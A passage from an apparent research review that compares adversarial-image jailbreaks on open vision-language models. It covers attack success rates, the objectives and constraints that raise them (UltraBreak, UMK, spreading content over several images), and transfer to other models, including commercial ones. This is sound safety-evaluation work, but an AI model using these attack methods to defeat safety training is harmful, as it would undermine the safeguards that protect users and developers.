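In a second version, the researchers drew a different target at each step from a set of affirmative answers they had written without reference to the questions. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to new SafeBench questions. The text-attack column gives the rate when the reply began with the fixed phrase and there was no image.

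| Model | Parameters | No attack | Text attack | Image, one phrase | Image, varied phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | about 4 billion | 1.9 | 40.1 | 20.5 | 93.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11 billion | 2.9 | 14.7 | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 2 billion | 3.4 | 16.0 | 48.3 | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7 billion | 18.5 | 45.3 | 43.2 | 87.3 |

With one target phrase, Phi's rate is 20.5 per cent, which makes it look like the most resistant of the four models by a wide margin, but its rate is the highest when the phrases vary. The model and test questions are the same in both columns, so the low figure reflected the attack rather than a lasting strength of Phi.

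A text attack that started Phi's reply with the target phrase produced unsafe replies in 40.1 per cent of cases, about twice as many as the image optimized to produce that phrase. An image attack with full access to the gradients should not do worse than a line of text with the same purpose. The image may have made Phi write the phrase and then stop or continue harmlessly. Varied targets would make that narrow solution harder to find and push the optimizer toward an image that makes the model comply more generally.

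The results with varied phrases don't show a consistent advantage for newer models, since LLaVA's rate lies between those of Phi and the other two. The rise in unsafe replies, as a share of the replies that were safe before the attack, was 93 per cent for Phi, 84 for LLaVA, 72 for Qwen2-VL and 64 for Llama. Llama did best, but it's also the largest model and has a different developer, encoder and connector from the others.

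The perturbation budget was loose, with a bound on each pixel value of 0.1 to 0.5. That is about 26 to 128 of 255 colour levels, or half that, depending on how the pixel values are scaled. The number of attack steps also varied by model. The results are therefore weak evidence about attackers who have to keep the picture looking normal, and small differences between models may reflect how well the settings suited each one.

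The judge is a more serious problem for the result on Phi. Llama Guard judged the answers without the questions, and the success rate it gave SafeBench's own attack on Phi was about four times the rate from a panel of judges. If some of the varied target phrases sound unsafe on their own, Llama Guard may also have flagged answers that contained such a phrase but nothing useful. Rahmatullaev and colleagues call the targets "affirmative" in some places and "malicious" in others, which makes this harder to rule out. Scoring the same answers with a judge that is also given the questions would show how much of the 93.4 per cent is real compliance.

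### Does encoding an image in patches make LLaVA weaker?

Rahmatullaev and colleagues suggest two reasons for LLaVA's high rates. Its safety alignment may be weaker, which fits its high baseline. It also encodes an image in several patches instead of one, which may give a perturbation more opportunities to influence the reply.

The explanation about patches doesn't distinguish LLaVA from the other three models. If "patches" means the small squares that a vision encoder processes, all four models use them. If it means the larger crops used in tiling, LLaVA-1.5 differs in the opposite way from what the explanation implies, because it encodes every picture once at a small fixed size, while the other three tile large pictures or encode them near their original size.

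The results don't fit either. LLaVA's rate under attack was lower than those of Llama and Qwen2-VL with one phrase, and lower than Phi's with varied phrases. Its rate was clearly the highest only without an attack. The questions in that test had no images, so image encoding can't have caused the high rate.

### The same gradient attack on three models

Wang, Wang and Zhang attacked MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL with PGD to test a defence, but their results without the defence are also useful for comparing releases. They optimized adversarial images for 2,500 steps on about 830 harmful requests paired with compliant replies, then tested them on 110 other requests, each accompanied by a randomly chosen image. The table gives the percentage of replies that the HarmBench classifier labelled harmful. The LLaVA-1.5 figures come from the supplement to *Steering Away from Harm*.

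| Model | Year | Harmless image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 2023 | 25 | 45 | 47 | 49 | 54 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2023 | 14 | 52 | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 2024 | 0 | 67 | 70 | 72 | 76 |

Qwen2-VL had the lowest rate with a harmless image, which was a perfect score, but the highest rate with an optimized image at every perturbation budget. With 110 requests, the 22-point gap between Qwen2-VL and MiniGPT-4 at 16/255 is too large to be due to chance.

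This doesn't prove that Qwen2-VL is easier to control. The researchers used steps four times larger on MiniGPT-4, which may have made the search coarser, and sampled that model's words more randomly. MiniGPT-4 may also have complied just as often but answered too poorly for the HarmBench classifier to count its replies as successful jailbreaks.

The models look much more alike in a second test from the same paper. This test used 12 other images and 55 requests from JailbreakBench, and the attacker optimized on the same requests used for testing. The researchers compared plain PGD with Auto-PGD and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum so that each step also depends on earlier gradients. The table shows success rates at 16/255.

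| Optimizer | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 71 | 69 | 75 |
| Auto-PGD | 75 | 81 | 76 |
| MI-FGSM | 78 | 87 | 80 |

With PGD, LLaVA-1.5 has the lowest attack success rate of the three models, but with either of the other optimizers it has the highest. There are only 55 requests, so one request changes the rate by almost 2 points, and most of the gaps could be chance. The attacker's best result is 78 per cent for MiniGPT-4, 87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 80 for Qwen2-VL. By this measure, Qwen2-VL, the 2024 model, falls between the two older models and shows no added resistance.

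The paper's defence looks almost complete when tested only with attack images made in advance, but it is weaker against images optimized to defeat it. The defence shifts the model's internal states away from a direction linked to harmful replies. At 16/255, it lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2-VL from 67 to 6 per cent, but the rate rose to 58 per cent when the researchers optimized new images against the defended model. The corresponding rates were 52, 5 and 30 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, and 45, 9 and 14 per cent on MiniGPT-4.

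### Better objectives keep raising the rates

The experiments by Cui, Li and colleagues on Qwen2-VL show the effect of the objective even more strongly than the results on Phi. An image made with the older method of Qi and colleagues succeeded on 1 per cent of their SafeBench requests. When they replaced the exact target wording with an objective that rewards any output close to it in meaning, the rate rose to 90 per cent. It was 82 per cent when they also required the image to keep working after random shifts, rotations and changes of size, which helps it transfer. Another existing attack, the Universal Master Key (UMK), optimizes an image and a piece of text together and reached 98 per cent.

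The newer attacks paired the image with an instruction to agree. That instruction alone succeeded in only 16 per cent of cases, so most of the effect must come from the image. All these rates are for the same 7-billion-parameter model, with the same test requests and judge.

*Seeing No Evil* also changed the objective, because it found that the gradient toward a harmful reply often conflicts with the model's attention to its safety instructions. When the new objective lowered that attention as well, the success rate on Qwen-VL rose from 68.8 to 94.4 per cent and the attack needed 40 per cent fewer steps. Under a tighter limit of 8/255 on pixel changes, the rate rose less, from 45.7 to 59.0 per cent. This suggests that a tight limit still constrains the attacker somewhat, even with a better objective.

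Newer attacks also outperform older ones on old models. *JaiLIP* (Mia and Amini, 2025) tested only MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, two designs from 2023. PGD at 16/255 raised the share of MiniGPT-4's continuations with at least one toxic attribute from 28.0 to 48.5 per cent. The paper's new attack, which penalizes visible change to the image instead of setting a hard limit on it, raised the share to 66.4 per cent. On BLIP-2, the share was 33.7 per cent without an attack, 62.8 with PGD and 69.2 with the new attack.

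This makes it risky to compare published rates for 2023 and 2026 models. The attack used on the older model may have been much weaker, and a rerun with a current method could raise that model's rate by 10 or 20 points. Running an old attack on a new model can also make the new model look more resistant than it is, as the 1 per cent rate for Qwen2-VL shows.

### What is known about the newest open models

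The next table collects white-box results on models released since 2024. Where a study tried several attacks, the table shows a range or lists the main ones. "None found" means a limited search found no white-box jailbreak result, so one may still exist. Rates from different studies are not directly comparable because the requests and judges differ.

| Model | Baseline rate | Rate under attack | Perturbation budget | Judge | Source |
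|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 20.5–93.4% | 0.1–0.5 per value | Llama Guard, answer only | Rahmatullaev and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 2.9% | 48.3–65.0% | 0.1–0.5 per value | Llama Guard, answer only | Rahmatullaev and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 3.4% | 48.3–72.9% | 0.1–0.5 per value | Llama Guard, answer only | Rahmatullaev and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0% | 67–76% | 16/255 to no limit | HarmBench classifier | Wang, Wang and Zhang |
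| Qwen2-VL 7B | 18% | 82–90%, newer image attacks | no limit | language model | Cui, Li and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.8% | 33.5%, 38.7% and 60.5% | 16/255 for the 60.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rashid and Dasu |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 15.5% | 28.2%, 31.7% and 47.7% | 16/255 for the 47.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rashid and Dasu |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL, GLM-4.1V | see the baseline table | none found | – | – | transfer tests only |
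| InternVL 2.5 and later | – | none found | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 | – | none found | – | – | – |
| Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, GLM-4.6V | – | none found | – | – | ready-made attacks only |

InternVL is a partial exception. In *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on a competition for attacks on VLMs, one team claims a white-box success rate of 98.9 per cent on a version of InternVL 2. The team changed both the image and the wording of the request, so the result can't be attributed to the image alone. When it tested the parts separately on Qwen-VL, the success rate was 72.8 per cent for optimizing without disguising the prompt, 64.6 per cent for disguising the prompt without optimizing, and 91.6 per cent for the full method. *Seeing No Evil* also includes an InternVL model among its white-box targets. Fox and colleagues' older comparison of Llama 3.2 Vision with LLaVA doesn't belong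 in the table because it measured wrong answers about photographs, not jailbreaks.

The three rates under attack for Llama 4 and Qwen3-VL come from different methods. The lowest is from the attack on image features by Shayegani and colleagues, the middle one is from UMK, and the highest is from an attack by Rashid and Dasu that spreads the harmful content over several images. Rashid and Dasu chose this approach because they suspected that safety training had mostly covered single images.

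The result supports their suspicion, but it isn't mainly evidence about perturbed pixels, because without an input filter, an unoptimized version of their attack did slightly better than the optimized one, with success rates of 50.5 per cent on Qwen3-VL and 62.9 per cent on Llama 4. The optimization helped get the images past a filter. In a separate test, Llama 4's estimated probability of refusing fell from about 83 to 44 per cent when the same content was spread out, although the model still recognized the content more than 90 per cent of the time. As with FigStep and its successor, changing the format was enough to get around much of the training.

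Rashid and Dasu's claim that modern VLMs withstand single-image attacks is harder to support. Both single-image attacks roughly doubled the baseline rate on both models. Rashid and Dasu also didn't run the attacks on LLaVA or MiniGPT-4, so their experiments can't show that the newer models resist better.

The best sign that newer models resist better comes from comparing UMK's results across papers. It succeeded on 98 per cent of SafeBench requests and 70 per cent of AdvBench requests when Cui, Li and colleagues ran it on Qwen2-VL, but on only 32 per cent of requests when Rashid and Dasu ran it on Qwen3-VL. The drop could reflect better safety training, but it could also reflect harder requests, a stricter judge or a shorter optimization. On MM-SafetyBench, the rate for Qwen2-VL was 55 per cent, so changing the requests alone can account for much of the difference. To test whether Qwen3-VL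 resists better, researchers would have to run the same attack on both models with the same requests, preferably using the newer objectives that substantially raised the rates on Phi and Qwen2-VL.

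## Whether models that share components share weaknesses

Most of the comparisons so far attack models one at a time, which shows how easily each can be jailbroken but not which component is responsible. Testing whether jailbreak images transfer between models can help show this. An image that exploits a weakness in one component, such as CLIP or Vicuna, should also work on other models that use that component.

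The prediction is most precise for the encoder. In symbols, a VLM's reply to an image x and a request q is

g( c( φ(x) ), q )

where φ is the encoder, c the connector and g the language model. The usual LLaVA recipe leaves φ frozen, so two models with the same CLIP compute identical features from the same picture, provided they resize it in the same way. If the picture jailbreaks only one of them, the difference must arise in c or g.

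By the same logic, models that share an encoder should misread the same altered pictures. An encoder-only attack gives one picture the features of another, so every model that uses the encoder receives the wrong features. Zini and colleagues leave transfer between architectures to future work, but earlier research loosely fits this prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues list four papers that report clear transfer, and three of them tried, at least in part, to make models misread a picture or write a chosen text, effects that transfer more easily than jailbreaks.

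### Images that work only where they were made

Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 open VLMs, mostly from the Prismatic suite. Every image they optimized on a single model jailbroke only that model, even when another model shared its encoder or language model. The result was the same whether the optimization started from random noise or a photograph, and for every set of harmful requests they used. The researchers compared each finished image with the unoptimized one it started from, so a target's ordinary willingness to answer didn't count as transfer.

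Attacking several VLMs together didn't improve transfer here, though it often does between image classifiers, because an input that fools several models is more likely to exploit something they have in common. The researchers optimized one image on each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even with new requests, but on none outside it. Much longer optimization didn't make the images transfer. Similarly, Rando and colleagues found that universal images optimized on the smaller Chameleon model had no effect on the larger one.

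*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that optimized text jailbreaks, by contrast, can transfer between Prismatic models, in a test that used no images. Success varied between targets, with some sign of stronger transfer when the source and target had the same language backbone. Models with a common backbone therefore seem to share weaknesses, but optimized images mostly fail to exploit them. The paper's explanation is that all the models receive the same words, whereas an image attack depends on how each model represents the picture internally.

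### How similar two models have to be

To find out when images do transfer, Schaeffer and colleagues compared nearly identical models. All started with the same CLIP, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same random values in the connector. The attacked model was trained on LLaVA-1.5's data in one stage, with the connector and language model trained together from the start. The other models differed from it in one detail of training.

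The table gives Claude 3 Opus's average rating of the replies, rescaled from a five-point scale to run from 0 to 100 per cent. The attacked model scored about 87.5 per cent, or 4.5 on the original scale. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| How the target differed | Score without the attack | Score with the transferred image |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training data (three versions) | about 15% | 40–60% |
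| Three epochs of training instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Two-stage training | – | no transfer |

These scores are averages, so 50 per cent could mean that half the requests succeeded or that most replies were moderately harmful.

Transfer weakened as training continued. The image worked best on versions of the model trained for 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, less well after two epochs and hardly at all after three. The 10-point rise at three epochs may be noise, because scores on many models fluctuated by about 10 points without any adversarial image.

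Two-stage training, the usual LLaVA recipe, completely prevented the jailbreak image from transferring between models. The models had the same design and starting weights, so a very small difference in the training recipe was enough to prevent transfer.

Attacking a group of near-copies restored most of the effect. Images optimized on eight of the nine models from these experiments scored close to the maximum on the model left out, except when that was the two-stage model. Groups of two worked less well, but better than a single model.

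The groups of eight helped the attacker a lot. When the target had trained for 1.5 epochs, for example, the group included some versions with less training and some with more, so the image had to work on models on either side of the target. An attacker would rarely have so many near-copies. The closest realistic case is a company that trains a public model a little further and keeps the new weights private. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so we can't tell from their results which pairs of commercial and public models would qualify.

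### The connector or overfitting

Schaeffer and colleagues think how image features enter the language model is critical for transfer. The first stage of two-stage training changes only the connector, so joint training starts with different connector weights. If that alone stops an image from transferring, the connector seems to matter a great deal.

A jailbreak image may fail to transfer between models that share a CLIP encoder, plausibly because their connectors process its features differently. Connectors are trained on the features of ordinary pictures, and two connectors may process those similarly. But a jailbreak image probably produces unusual features, which training does little to prepare the connectors for, so they may turn the same features into very different visual tokens.

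However, the two-stage experiment doesn't isolate the connector. The language model also learns differently when it starts with a connector that already works, so both the connector and the language model differ by the end. The experiment also compares only one pair of training recipes. Training two one-stage models that differ only in the connector's random starting weights would be a cleaner test of whether the starting point matters.

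The researchers also suggest that the images overfit because an image has many more possible versions than a short text, which gives the optimizer too much freedom. The encoders remove some of this freedom by shrinking the image before processing it, but the optimizer still has far more than in a text attack.

If each model has its own large set of images that jailbreak it, the optimizer may find an image that jailbreaks eight models at once, even if the sets are unrelated. In that case, the image would be no more likely than any other to jailbreak a ninth model. This fits the finding that optimizing an image against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing one against a single model and reached the same loss.

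Overfitting and differences between connectors could both limit transfer. If overfitting is the main obstacle, restricting the kinds of images the optimizer can produce should improve transfer, even to models with different connectors. Such restrictions should help much less if connector differences are the main obstacle.

### Toxicity transfer among three early models

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023, before these failures were reported, that jailbreak images transferred between models. They tested each optimized image on all three of their models. The table shows the percentage of continuations with at least one toxic attribute.

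| Image optimized on | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna) | InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | LLaVA (Llama 2 Chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8 | 34.2 | 9.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 17.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4 | 61.3 | 20.6 |
| LLaVA | 44.8 | 46.5 | 52.3 |

Every transferred image raised toxicity, and the increase was largest when images were transferred between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which share components. On InstructBLIP, the image from MiniGPT-4 produced 86 per cent of the increase that InstructBLIP's own image did. In the other direction, the figure was 54 per cent. On LLaVA, the images from MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP produced only 20 and 26 per cent of the increase that LLaVA's own image did.

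This is what one would expect if models that share components also share weaknesses, but MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP have more in common than most pairs of Prismatic models. Besides the frozen Vicuna, they share BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former, so their connectors started with the same learned queries, although InstructBLIP's developers trained its connector further. They may be closer to the near-copies that Schaeffer and colleagues tested than to two independently trained models with the same encoder.

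Shared parts can't explain all of the transfer. The adversarial image optimised on LLaVA raised toxicity by 10 to 12 points on the other two models, although LLaVA's encoder, connector and backbone are different from theirs. These figures slightly favour the attacker because Qi and colleagues report the best of four perturbation budgets for each pair.

Guan and colleagues later repeated the experiment with images made using estimated gradients, and measured toxicity in the same way. Whichever model the image came from, the rate was between 61.4 and 61.6 per cent on LLaVA and between 63.1 and 64.2 per cent on InstructBLIP. Transfer looks even more successful here than in the earlier experiment, but the result is harder to trust because such similar rates could come either from perfect transfer or from a set-up in which almost any image leads to toxic text.

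They appear to have reused the no-attack rates of Qi and colleagues instead of measuring a new baseline, because the rates match to the decimal and, for MiniGPT-4, even the margins of error are the same. They ran the models without additional system prompts, which could by itself make Llama 2 Chat more likely to continue toxic text. LLaVA's rate also stayed between about 60 and 61 per cent from the smallest perturbation budget to unlimited changes. Testing an unoptimized noisy image in the same set-up would show how much of these rates came from the attack.

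### Leaving one model out

Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested transfer between more varied models. They optimized an image on the summed losses of three of their four VLMs, then tested it on the fourth. The table shows the percentage of replies from the left-out model that were unsafe. The baseline was run without an image.

| Model left out | Baseline | Image, one phrase | Image, varied phrases |
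|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5 | 31.4 | 32.2 |

Only LLaVA gives clearly more unsafe replies when shown images optimized for other models. The optimization did work on the models the images were made for, where they produced unsafe replies in 24 to 96 per cent of cases. The paper's abstract claims transfer across models, but the discussion of the results describes a trend only for LLaVA.

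Even LLaVA's 13- or 14-point rise may not come from optimizing the image on the other three models. Using different prompts, Zhang, Feng and colleagues raised the attack success rate against LLaVA-1.5 by 39 points with a blank white image. Including a blank or random image in the leave-one-out test would have shown whether optimization added anything.

A shared encoder is also an unlikely explanation. Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.5 are both usually described as using the 336-pixel version of CLIP. If that explained why an image made partly on Phi worked on LLaVA, an image made partly on LLaVA should also have worked on Phi, but Phi's rate barely changed. However, the two models prepare images differently, which could disrupt a finely tuned perturbation before it reaches the encoder.

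### UltraBreak

In February 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues reported much stronger transfer with an attack called UltraBreak. It restricts the optimizer to smoother patterns that survive small distortions and rewards replies for having the right meaning rather than one exact wording. They optimized an image on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and tested it on five other open models.

The attack also adds a typed instruction to agree, so the table includes the success rate with this instruction and no image. The researchers didn't report that rate for Kimi-VL. All figures are percentages of harmful requests that the target fulfilled.

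| Target | SafeBench, no attack | SafeBench, instruction only | SafeBench, UltraBreak | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, instruction only | AdvBench, UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 23 | 51 | 73 | 2 | 10 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14 | 12 | 60 | 0 | under 1 | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80 | 92 | 88 | 21 | 91 | 93 |
| Kimi-VL | 39 | – | 68 | 4 | – | 30 |
| GLM-4.1V Thinking | 46 | 8 | 66 | 2 | 2 | 30 |

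LLaVA-1.6's high rates are almost no evidence of transfer, because the typed instruction works just as well without the image. The results for Qwen2.5-VL are much better evidence. On AdvBench, the model fulfilled few requests when they were sent alone or with the typed instruction, but it fulfilled more than a third with the image. A second evaluator, StrongREJECT, scores how specific and convincing a harmful reply is from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-VL's average score on AdvBench rose from 0.02 to 0.27, so the replies contained more than a changed tone or an empty phrase of agreement.

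Older attacks made with the same source model didn't transfer. On SafeBench, the five targets fulfilled an average of 41 per cent of requests without an attack, 41 per cent with an image made using Qi and colleagues' method, and 71 per cent with UltraBreak. UMK shows the clearest overfitting. Its image and text succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Qwen2-VL but on less than 1 per cent of requests to Qwen-VL-Chat, which fulfilled 23 per cent without an attack.

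Cui, Li and colleagues also tested the new objective without the restrictions on the image. On SafeBench, the attack's success rate rose on the source model, Qwen2-VL, but its average on four other models fell from 72 to 52 per cent. On Qwen2.5-VL, it fell from 60 to 27 per cent on SafeBench and from 36 to 2 per cent on AdvBench. The unrestricted image relied on features specific to Qwen2-VL, as would be expected if it had overfitted to that model.

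The objective also contributed. When the researchers kept the restrictions but returned to rewarding one exact wording, the average on the other four models fell to 56 per cent on SafeBench and 40 per cent on AdvBench. On Qwen2.5-VL alone, the figures fell to 20 and 3 per cent. They suggest that the restrictions make the optimization harder and a more flexible target makes it easier again.

UltraBreak's images contain shapes that look like letters. Cui, Li and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer between models because VLMs from different developers all learn to recognize text and simple patterns. If they are right, the attack is more like FigStep's written requests than the faint noise in the panda picture, and it exploits a shared ability more than a flaw in a common component.

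The pattern across targets supports this view only weakly. Qwen2.5-VL comes from the same developer as the source model, but its jailbreak rate on AdvBench was only 6 points above those of Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V, from other model families. Qwen-VL-Chat had a far higher rate, but its older training may make it easier to jailbreak. Size also mattered, as images made on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL generally transferred better than those made on the 2-billion-parameter version, and smaller versions of Qwen2.5-VL were generally easier to jailbreak than larger ones.

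Transfer to commercial models was modest or absent. On a selection of less extreme requests, UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26 to 39 per cent on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28 to 42 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 on Claude 3 Haiku. On another selection, the rate rose from 24 to 26 per cent on GPT-5 and fell from 30 to 20 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each test probably used about 50 requests, judging by the percentages, so the rise on GPT-5 may be a single request. Cui, Li and colleagues attribute the weak results on these two larger models to the gap in size, but safety training or filters around the models could also explain them.

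### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The toxicity test of Qi and colleagues uses text openings that already tend to produce offensive continuations, so an image only has to make the output slightly more offensive. Schaeffer and colleagues require a reply that is both harmful and useful to the attacker, so the model has to stop refusing and write a competent answer. The results of Cui, Li and colleagues support this distinction, because when they measured compliance, images made by the same older method did not increase it on average.

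High baselines, the rates at which models give harmful replies without an attack, account for other reports of transfer. Niu and colleagues, who developed ImgJP, claimed that images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke LLaVA, InstructBLIP and other models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Niu's group reported no baselines, and that LLaVA's success rate of about 25 per cent was close to what Schaeffer's group saw on its own models without an attack. When Schaeffer's group gave LLaVA one of the published example requests with no image, it wrote almost the same harmful reply as in the published example. Niu and colleagues also counted any reply that didn't start with a listed refusal phrase as a success, even if it was nonsense.

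UltraBreak's results on Qwen2.5-VL hold up against both objections, so they do differ from those of the Prismatic experiments. The attacks differ in their restrictions, objectives and added instruction, and the removal tests suggest that transfer to Qwen2.5-VL depends on both the restrictions and the new objective. Schaeffer and colleagues had already written that transfer might require better constraints, regularization or optimization, and they explicitly did not claim that transferable images don't exist.

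UltraBreak worked across models with different connectors, which weakens the case for the connector as the main barrier but doesn't rule it out. Connectors may process arbitrary pixel patterns very differently but letter-like shapes similarly, because every developer trains them to pass on readable text. In that case, an image with letter-like shapes could succeed on a model with a different connector where an unrestricted image would fail.

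Neither result shows whether a shared encoder or backbone helps an image transfer once it no longer overfits. The Prismatic models are well suited to testing this. Researchers could make restricted images on one of them and compare how well they transfer to models with the same encoder, the same backbone, both or neither, using an unoptimized image as the baseline.
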